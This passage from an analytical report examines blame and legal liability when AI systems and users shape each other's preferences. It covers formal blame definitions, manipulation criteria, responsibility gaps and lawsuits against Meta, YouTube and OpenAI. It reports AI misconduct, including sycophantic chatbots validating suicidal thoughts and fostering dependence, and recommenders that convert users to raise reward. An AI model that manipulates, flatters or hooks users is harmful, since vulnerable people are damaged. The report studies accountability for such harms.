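*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would instead limit how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences. At each step it measures the distance between her expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, and it limits both the total over time and the speed of change. These limits would catch a feed that transforms someone's preferences in a week. But because they ignore the direction of the change, they could allow a slow drift into gambling and block a rapid, welcome recovery from it.

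#### Education and therapy

Teachers and therapists set out to change what people value, so a standard that counted every such change as harmful would be useless. An adult might seek therapy because she avoids other people. She can't fully imagine what enjoying company will be like, but she wants to want it, she can ask how the method works, and she can stop. Her consent and her higher-order preferences both support the change, even though it moves her away from her present tastes.

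The scoring guide in *HumanAgencyBench* would work badly in this case. If the patient says that staying at home matters more to her than seeing friends, a therapist who raises an unrequested counterargument loses three points. That rule is sensible for a general assistant, but not for a service whose user has asked to be challenged. A process standard therefore has to reflect what the person signed up for.

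Consent cannot be necessary in every case. Schoolchildren do not consent to their education, and someone with severe depression may refuse help for which she is later grateful. Defenders of education therefore have to rely on other features of the process. A good history lesson, for instance, gives pupils reasons they can examine and leaves them better able to criticise the teacher. Indoctrination may produce equally contented adults, but it makes them less able to question what they learned.

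A fair process is not enough to rule out harm either. Honest therapy with full consent can still leave a patient worse off, and it would be odd to deny that it harmed her just because nobody manipulated her. Recognising this kind of harm requires a standard for judging outcomes. The line between fair and unfair influence is also uncertain. Alongside harmful manipulation, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses some forms of persuasion that "some might regard as neutral or even beneficial".

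### Choosing a baseline and choosing a standard

The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of standard, which is the scale we use to score both the baseline and what actually happened. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), for example, defines harm by comparison with two baselines, a world without the AI companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely user might be better off than she would be with no companion but worse off than she would be with a better one. Neither comparison determines whether to judge her welfare by the preferences she had before she grew attached to the companion or by the preferences she has now.

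In Bob's case, suppose that a rival app would have converted him one step later. By his initial preferences, the rival's feed would score −190, so the harm from the actual feed shrinks from 330 to 110. By his preferences at each moment, the rival's feed would score +10, so the benefit grows from 70 to 90. This change of baseline affects only the amount of harm or benefit, and which preferences we use still determines whether the result is a harm or a benefit. But a different baseline could turn the harm into a benefit too. If the rival would have shown him something that his original self scored at −200 a step, the actual feed would count as a benefit even by his initial preferences.

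People who agree about what is good can still disagree about the baseline. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines, and the patient dies from a rare allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, because that is what she did. Beckers and colleagues use this kind of case to argue for a default utility instead of a default action. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is implicitly comparing it with no treatment. Whether the doctor is to blame is a separate question. A platform that defends its feed by pointing to normal industry practice is also choosing a baseline, and a user may reasonably compare the feed with something else.

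### Harms that need no ruling on preferences

Some outcomes are bad by almost any standard. Richens and colleagues quote the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's list of harms, which includes pain, disease, disability and death. They also describe Matthew Hanser's account, on which a person suffers harm by losing a basic good. If a chatbot's advice leads a user to injure himself, an investigator can call the injury a harm without deciding whether the user's earlier or later preferences were the right ones.

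A list of bad outcomes helps to identify which outcomes matter, but we still need a causal definition to connect them to somebody's action. Richens and colleagues point out that Hanser's account cannot distinguish a loss caused by an assistant from one caused by the market. Harman's list is also incomplete, since a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner without leaving him in a bad state.

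This approach suits financial loss well, because money provides a measure of harm that a feed cannot easily change. In an example from the same paper, Alice invests $80 and lets an AI assistant manage the investment, which it multiplies by 20 to raise her expected return. If the market would have caused her to lose $100 without the assistant's help, she now loses $2,000, so the assistant has harmed her by the additional $1,900.

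Even the clearest cases have exceptions. People disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain harms the patient. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default utility. A chatbot might also persuade a user to welcome an injury. The injury would then not count as harm by his final preferences, but that is a reason to reject final preferences as the standard, since the same influence produced both the injury and his approval of it.

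Psychological dependence is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites multiple studies in which AI products optimised for engagement, such as some companions, fostered dependence. If a dependent user loses sleep or her job, those losses can be counted directly. But if she only prefers the companion to her friends, whether she has been harmed depends on the standard used, as it does for the X users whose political opinions moved to the right.

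## Knowledge, control and intention as conditions of blame

A company can cause a harmful preference shift without deserving blame for it, since blame also depends on the company's knowledge, control and intentions. A feedback loop complicates these judgments because the people who run it learn more about its effects over time, while those effects may become harder to reverse.

### Two formal definitions

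Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the difference an action makes to the probability of a bad outcome. If the agent did a and could have done a′ instead, that difference is

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

These are probabilities from before the agent acted. The degree of blameworthiness then makes an allowance for cost:

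blameworthiness = δ · (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is zero if a′ costs no more than a. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If there are several alternatives, the highest result counts.

For example, suppose a company believes that its feed has a 30% chance of giving a user a gambling habit, and that a neutral feed would have a 10% chance. Then δ is 0.2. If the neutral feed costs 40 units more and N is 100, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12.

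The allowance for cost is meant for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would excuse a company in the same way for protecting its advertising revenue. But the analyst must decide which costs count and how large N should be, so the formula can't settle whether protecting revenue is an excuse.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines responsibility, which he treats as weaker than blame but necessary for it. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that some other action would have been better in one of two ways:

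- The outcome would have been less likely.
- The outcome would have been equally likely, but the agent would have been less likely to cause it.

Beckers counts an AI system as controlling any action that results from its program running correctly. This standard is much less demanding than the one philosophers usually apply to people.

The two definitions give different results when two assassins aim at the same victim, each certain that the other will shoot. Both fire, and the faster bullet kills the victim. Neither assassin believed that not firing would make the death less likely, so δ is zero for both, and neither is blameworthy for the death under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Under his definition, the faster assassin is responsible because he could have avoided being the killer without making the death more likely.

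Platforms can offer the same excuse as the assassins, that a rival would have shown her these videos if they had not. Beckers's verdict is more plausible here, because otherwise two rivals could each escape blame by pointing to the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are aware of the problem. In their example, many fishermen overfish because each expects the others to, and each may have very low blameworthiness. If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, its blameworthiness is close to 1, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide it among the fishermen.

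### What a developer can foresee as the loop runs

Both definitions use acyclic models, so an analyst has to unroll a loop and judge each decision separately. The result depends on whose probabilities the analyst uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the drug's warnings. They judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings.

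The user and feed example shows how this standard changes over time. Suppose the content is about betting, and the user comes to harm if her preference p passes 2 in round 3. Before launch, the developer reasonably thinks there is a 10% chance that exposure raises preferences as in the model (a = 0.5) and a 90% chance that it has no effect (a = 0). With the personalised feed, p will reach 2.26 in round 3 if there is an effect and stay at 1 if there is none. With an unpersonalised feed, p would not rise above 1.5 in either case. Leaving costs aside, the decision to launch the personalised feed has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.1.

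By round 2, p has risen to 1.9. Suppose the monitoring data are 81 times as likely if the feed has an effect as if it has none. By Bayes' rule, the developer's odds that the feed has an effect then rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. The developer can still switch off personalisation, which would bring p down to 1.5 in round 3. The decision to continue therefore has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.9, nine times that of the decision to launch.

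A developer who never looked at the data could not use the original 10% as an excuse, just as the doctor could not use his ignorance of the warnings. It is harder to say how much monitoring a developer owes its users, because a short test can miss most of the effect if people respond slowly.

A developer who waits can also lose the chance to prevent harm. In the feed with two settings, a single round of promotion permanently moved a user's preference to 3. After that, ending the promotion makes no difference, so δ is zero for the decision to continue it, and any blame for the shift belongs to earlier decisions. The most blameworthy decisions are therefore likely to come after the developer can see the drift and before it becomes irreversible.

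Starting a loop can also be seriously blameworthy if there were warnings. OpenAI had some warning before it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so the release is harder to excuse than a drift that nobody could have expected. But the company withdrew the update quickly, which limits its blame for letting the loop continue.

#### When a human reviews the system's decisions

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) also judge each party by what it should have known. In their main case, an AI system decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the decision for a human reviewer. If the decision turns out badly, they ask whether a human working alone would have made the same mistake.

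| Would a human alone have made the mistake? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |
| Yes | Yes | The human who decided |

The second row is surprising because flagging the case would not have changed the outcome. Qi and colleagues argue that a responsible system should always consider whether asking for help might prevent a bad outcome. This is a reasonable way to judge the system's conduct, but it makes the system responsible for an outcome that, by their own comparison, asking for help could not have prevented.

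A feedback loop also makes the comparison with a human working alone unreliable. A content moderator who has spent a year reviewing a system's decisions may have learned to overlook the same things it does. She would then make the same mistake alone, and if the system flags the case, the framework holds her responsible for an error she learned from the system. Comparing the system's decisions with those of a moderator who had never used it would avoid this problem.

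### Who could have prevented the outcome

An agent has strategic responsibility for an outcome if it had a way to prevent it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, add that the agent must have been able to prevent it given what it knew. For example, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the bad outcome is a mismatch. If one picks heads and the other tails, either could have prevented the mismatch by choosing differently, so each is causally responsible. But neither knew which choice would prevent it, so neither is strategically responsible. A user is in the same position if they want to get rid of diet videos but don't know which of two tags to mute.

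*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) combines strategic responsibility with causal contribution. In the paper's example, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison into a drink, and a waiter serves it. A guard could have intervened but did nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have.

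| Party | Contributed causally | Could have prevented it | Combined responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |

The combined test gives the right result for the waiter, but it does not blame the guard, because Karimian and colleagues do not count doing nothing as a cause. That would be a serious gap in judging companies. A regulator or an app store that knew about a harmful feed and ignored it would resemble the guard, but a platform would not, because it keeps recommending videos while it ignores the data. The framework also assumes that everyone can see all past moves, but a user sees only her own feed.

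Each party in a feedback loop can change different things. The developer builds the system and the operator runs it. They may be different companies, as with TikTok in the United States. The table is based on the model in which the user's preference settles at 2.5, with the added assumption that skipping the content halves b, the strength of personalisation.

| Party | Possible change | Resulting preference | What the party can know |
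|---|---|---|---|
| User | Skip this content | 1.88 | What she has seen and chosen |
| User | Leave the app | 1 | What she has seen and chosen |
| Operator | Drop the fixed boost | 1.67 | Effects across many users, if it tests for them |
| Operator | Drop personalisation | 1.5 | Effects across many users, if it tests for them |
| Developer | Train the system for a different objective | Depends on the design | Results of tests before release |

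The user can change the outcome as much as anyone by leaving, but she may not know that her preference is changing, and she would have to give up everything else she uses the app for. The more she comes to like the content, the more she would give up. Her control therefore tends to weaken as the loop runs, while the operator gathers the evidence it needs to act. The developer can't observe every use of its system, but it may be the only one able to remove an incentive that affects all its users.

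### Intention and manipulation

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently if that thing had been settled in advance. In their example, Louis bombs a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, and the bomb also kills Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would have planted it whatever happened to Sibella. He therefore intended to kill only Rufus. He is still blameworthy for Sibella's death, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of degree of blameworthiness does not depend on intention.

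The same test applies to the recommender that turned Bob, who disliked conspiracy theories, into a believer. Converting him at once earns the system 800 over ten steps. If he were going to be converted by the second step whatever the system did, leaving him alone at the first step would earn 10 instead of −100, for a total of 910. Showing him the content at that step would then earn less than leaving him alone, so under the definition, the system showed it in order to change him. A system that ranks videos only by the next click would behave the same way whether or not Bob changed, so his conversion would be a side effect. The test assumes that the agent maximises its expected reward, which a real trained system may not do.

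Intention is one of four possible criteria for manipulation that Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
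- Harm: the influence leaves her worse off.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine incentive, intent and harm into a single definition of manipulation, because each has problems. An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary, since a system may never act on it, and a system without one can learn manipulation by imitating human writing. A definition without intent would count a recommender's random experiment as manipulation if it happened to cause harm. Requiring harm would exclude a hidden nudge that benefits the person but bypasses her judgment.

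They consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but does not agree. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even with full knowledge of the influence. The disagreement matters for video feeds because most users know that an algorithm picks their videos, but few know how it is changing their tastes.

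A trained system could meet all four criteria without anyone at the company wanting to manipulate users. The incentive comes from the training set-up, and covertness and harm depend on the user. Only intent depends on the trained system itself, and the 2023 definition does not require consciousness. Researchers could test for intent by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether it adapts. For example, they could retrain a recommender on simulated users whose later clicks are not affected by conspiracy videos. If the recommender had been showing those videos to influence later clicks, it should stop showing them.

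Evidence of intent would show that the behaviour was no accident, but it would not make the system a suitable target for blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems. They also cite Baron's view that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that wants more viewing time and doesn't care how its recommender gets it could meet that description.

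### Acts that flow from implanted preferences

Suppose Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, harasses a shopkeeper accused in the videos of taking part in a plot. Whether he is to blame depends partly on whether it matters how he came to his views.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility depends only on the present structure of a person's will. On his view, someone acts freely when he is moved by a desire that he wants to be moved by. After his conversion, Bob is glad to be a conspiracy theorist, so Frankfurt would hold him responsible. A user who keeps scrolling but wishes she could stop would be less responsible, because she does not identify with the desire that moves her.

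Other philosophers think the history of the will matters too. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines that Ann has become devoted to her work through her own choices, while her colleague Beth has other priorities. Brainwashers then give Beth Ann's values overnight. The two now have the same kind of will, but Mele argues that Beth is not autonomous in the same way, because the change bypassed her capacity to control what she values. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reach a similar conclusion in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that a person is responsible for an act only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own, partly by coming to see herself as a fair target for praise and blame. Someone with newly implanted values has had no chance to make the process behind her acts her own.

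A purely structural view has the awkward result that thorough manipulation leaves its victim more responsible than partial manipulation does. Bob has an excuse if the recommender changes what he wants but not what he wants to want, yet he loses that excuse if it changes both. Historical views avoid this result, but their defenders must explain which histories excuse a person, since nobody chooses their upbringing either.

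Feeds fall between brainwashing and upbringing. A feed usually changes a user through many small choices she makes to watch, so it does not simply bypass her. But she may never get a chance to consider the change as a whole. On a historical view, her responsibility therefore depends partly on whether she could have noticed the change, thought about it and resisted it. If she knew what the feed was doing and could easily have stopped, she may be responsible for what follows because she chose to keep watching.

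Like Frankfurt's account, the formal definitions by default use the beliefs and values an agent has when she acts, whatever their history. An analyst can still take history into account by using the probabilities the agent should have had, but these may be hard to determine for someone whom a chatbot has misled. In the simulated conversations about vaccines, the user reasoned correctly but did not know that the bot was sycophantic. If nobody had warned her, it would be harsh to say that she should have known better.

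Blaming the user does not excuse the company. Even if Bob is fully responsible for harassing the shopkeeper, the company may also be to blame for converting him, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes it may seem that nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines make this inevitable. His argument runs as follows:

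1. People are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker can no longer predict or control what it does in a given situation.
3. Its operator can't control it sufficiently either.
4. Society can't realistically do without such machines.
5. There will therefore be harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

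In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has to learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of its normal operation. Matthias adds that as the maker loses influence over such a machine, its environment, including its many users, gains influence. This fits the slow loop, in which the users who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up influenced the model together but none of them controlled it.

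*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly argues that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over AI agents. But blame doesn't require complete control. We blame a dog's owner for letting it loose near a playground, even though she can't predict everything it will do.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, supports this objection with the example of an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict. She makes no effort to identify the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, so a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs asks believers in gaps to specify what the machine's autonomy would excuse in such cases. Matthias himself concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings.

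Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He understands responsibility as having to answer for what one has done, which does not require fault. If a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck, he still owes the parents an explanation. Kiener holds that anyone who causes a harm they were obliged to guard against must answer for it. An AI system can have many such people behind it, including engineers, testers and users. In the GPT-4o case, this would include OpenAI but probably not the users who rated its answers, since they had no obligation to guard against sycophancy.

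Other papers reject the idea of a responsibility gap. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. It argues that the real danger is a "control gap", in which a machine's own control is too weak to keep its risks acceptable. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) rejects the responsibility gap even more firmly. It argues that AI concentrates human responsibility, with designers answering for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its output.

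These replies work less well when the difficulty comes from the number of people involved, a problem Königs deliberately sets aside. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees that, in certain group decisions, responsibility can avoid both gaps and fragmentation among the members only if a single member dictates the result. The theorem does not directly cover feedback loops, but it suggests that shared control may leave responsibility incomplete or fragmented.

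When an AI system and its users change each other, a responsibility gap is most plausible for early drift that a careful developer could not have foreseen and that monitoring had not yet revealed. Matthias would say that nobody is responsible for this drift, while Kiener would say that the developer still has to answer to the people affected, even if the developer does not deserve blame. Once the drift shows up in the data, the developer can no longer plead ignorance, and the argument for a gap becomes much weaker.

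## How law assigns liability for feedback between systems and users

A court has to decide who pays, even when it is unclear who is to blame. Judges and juries use tests much older than AI, and most of these tests require them to pick one point in a feedback loop and treat earlier events as background and later ones as consequences.

Suppose a video app introduces autoplay in March. A teenager watches more, the feed adapts to whatever keeps her watching, and in September a doctor diagnoses her with depression.

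### Where legal tests break a loop

Under the but-for test, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the app had never had autoplay. The plaintiff's complaint sets this baseline because the court treats the conduct she complains about as the start of the feedback loop. Everything that followed counts as a consequence, including her own choices.

If she used two apps and either alone would have made her ill, neither passes the but-for test. Many US courts therefore ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, which restores the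 but-for test. Judges omit that sentence when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm alone.

Even when an AI system and its user have changed each other, a company is liable in negligence only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen when it acted. OpenAI relies on this limit in a Florida suit over a mass shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

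A defendant can also argue that someone's later act broke the chain of causes, but this argument is weak when the harm comes from a feedback loop. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, a later act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act made the defendant's conduct negligent. Autoplay exists to keep people watching, so the teenager's long nights on the app hardly break the chain. The argument is stronger in cases of suicide. Many US courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ends liability, unless the defendant had a duty to prevent it or caused an uncontrollable impulse.

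Comparative fault divides responsibility for damages between the parties without singling out one part of the feedback loop as the cause. If a jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the user, she receives $800,000. Jurors choose the shares without a formula, but the shares must add up to 100%, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. California law requires a child to be only as careful as a reasonable child of the same age, so a user whose loop began when she was six may bear little fault.

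Design defect law assigns liability for the feedback loop based on the product's design at release. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account safer designs that were feasible. The plaintiff must prove that the design caused her harm, but does not have to prove carelessness.

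### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The first US jury trial over addictive social media design ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

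According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube*, K.G.M. blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. Of these features, only the recommendations necessarily adapt to the user. The others keep her on the platform for longer, which gives the recommender more behaviour to learn from.

Both companies denied causing her problems. Meta said, and repeated in July, that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appealed to users' own choices, asking why people would keep using a product "if people feel like they're not having a good experience", according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Google argued that YouTube is not social media in the way Instagram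 is.

The jury found against both companies, answering yes to every question on negligence and failure to warn by ten votes to two, as Good Morning America reported. Jurors decided separately whether negligence in the design or operation of the platform was a substantial factor in the harm and whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor, a question that appears in the *Verdict Form Meta*. The first question involves a comparison with a more carefully designed app, and the second with the same app carrying an adequate warning.

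On a further *Verdict Form*, jurors had to divide responsibility for K.G.M.'s harm by percentage. They assigned 70% to Meta, 30% to YouTube and none to K.G.M. or anyone else. Meta's share of the $3 million in compensation is therefore $2.1 million. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). YouTube objected that nothing showed it "actually believed its service was harming youth".

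The jury's finding that the apps were a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s illness does not mean they were the main cause, because a substantial factor can be one of many. The jury also did not have to decide how much the feeds had changed what she wanted.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but Kuhl held that it does not cover the companies' design choices. She wrote that the evidence showed harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, and the appeals court had not ruled by early December.

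Other cases have done less to develop the law. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. A second Los Angeles trial never got past jury selection, and settlements left the question of causation undecided. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap did the same in November.

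### Lawsuits over chatbots

No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot caused a user's death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The rejection was provisional, because the judge said only that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the evidence on causation never went to trial. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at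 a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), which may leave later claimants with little to collect.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), his parents allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). If the family can prove this, OpenAI will have a harder time arguing that the death was unforeseeable.

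In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards. With each point, OpenAI traces the harm to Adam, either before the feedback between him and ChatGPT began or at one of his own messages, whereas his family's complaint traces it to the release of GPT-4o.

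A California judge coordinated Raine's case with eleven others in February 2026. The family had opposed this and OpenAI had supported it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The petition that led to the order describes the alleged design defects, which include a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations. All but the mannerisms affect how earlier messages shape later ones, so the plaintiffs are in effect suing over the fast loop.

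By December, the group had grown to 33 suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Product liability law would not apply to a service, so the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. In one recent suit, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas unprompted. This allegation concerns who started the feedback loop, which investigators can check in the chat logs more easily than what kept it going.

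| Case | What a court or jury has decided about causation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | Negligence and failure to warn were substantial factors in her harm | On appeal |
| Second Los Angeles trial | Nothing | Settled |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Nothing | Settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Nothing | Pending with 32 other suits |

State governments have brought cases that rely less on individual causation. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. A deception claim concerns what a company told its customers, so a state may be able to win without proving what happened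 in any one user's conversations. US authorities similarly pursued the trader Navinder Sarao for spoofing rather than for causing the Flash Crash.

### The defendants' best arguments

Zuckerberg's question about why people keep using a product they dislike is serious. Millions of people use feeds without becoming ill, and an adult who could stop and doesn't bears some responsibility for the result. But continued use is weak evidence of benefit when the use itself changes what the person wants, as with the converted Bob, who also kept watching. The argument is strongest for adults who knew what the system was doing to them and weakest for someone who started in primary school.

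A victim's prior vulnerability is more likely to reduce the damages than to defeat liability. Under a long-standing rule, a defendant can be liable for harming a vulnerable person even if a sturdier person would have been unhurt. But the defendant pays only for the harm it added to an existing condition. If the preference in the two-equation example were an injury, the platform would pay for everything the feed added, including all of the joint part that the Shapley value splits equally.

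The free-speech defence has more support in recent case law. YouTube's lawyers argued that K.G.M. had targeted speech directly by attacking features such as "likes, notifications, and curated feeds". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. But the majority expressly left open whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, which are pure feedback loops. Kuhl ruled that neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 bars the design claims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

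The companies have a good point, though, that design is hard to separate from content. Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, but an endless feed would not keep people watching if they didn't want to see the videos. Autoplay and notifications can be judged separately from what they deliver, but a recommender is harder to judge this way because it affects people through the content it selects. Appeals courts may therefore treat recommenders differently from the other features.

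Defendants' most important argument in future trials will probably be that the evidence of causation is weak. A plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. Suppose 10 in 1,000 teenagers would develop a disorder without a feature and 15 in 1,000 develop it with the feature. If the feature protects nobody, 5 of the 15 cases would not have occurred without it, so the probability that the feature caused any given case is 33%. (This is the same calculation as Stecher and Baumgärtner's degree of necessity.) For this reason, some US courts have looked for evidence that an exposure at least doubled the risk.

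Much of the research does not meet that standard. The experiments on X found no detectable effect on well-being from switching the algorithm on or off, and the study of delusional users' chat logs could not rule out other explanations. But a trial also includes evidence about one person, such as her usage records, messages and medical history, which can raise the probability in her case. The calculation also leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but became sicker because of the feature.

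### European rules

EU law relies more on duties that apply before anyone sues. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm, but the ban may not apply if the distortion came from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control.

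The first of these bans contains a but-for test. The technique must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to make one she would not otherwise have made. This test works well for a single purchase that a chatbot tricks someone into, but less well for a feed that changes tastes over a year, because each decision to watch another video may be informed.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. An example might be a credit-scoring system that learns from defaults its own interest rates helped to cause. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit,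 and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Although Article 15 is the rule that best describes the problem, it generally does not cover the loops that have led to the most litigation, because ordinary video feeds and general-purpose chatbots are mostly not high-risk under the Act.

The Digital Services Act does apply to those feeds. Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks arising from their design, including risks to mental well-being. This assessment must cover the design of their recommenders. The platforms must then reduce these risks, for example by changing the recommender. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which resembles setting b to 0 in the two-equation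 example. The Act thus makes these platforms responsible for monitoring the loop while it runs. Users can seek compensation for damage from a breach, but they still have to prove that the breach caused it.

The new Product Liability Directive is the most important change for compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software as a product, even when used through the cloud, so the argument that a chatbot is only a service should carry less weight than in California. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release.

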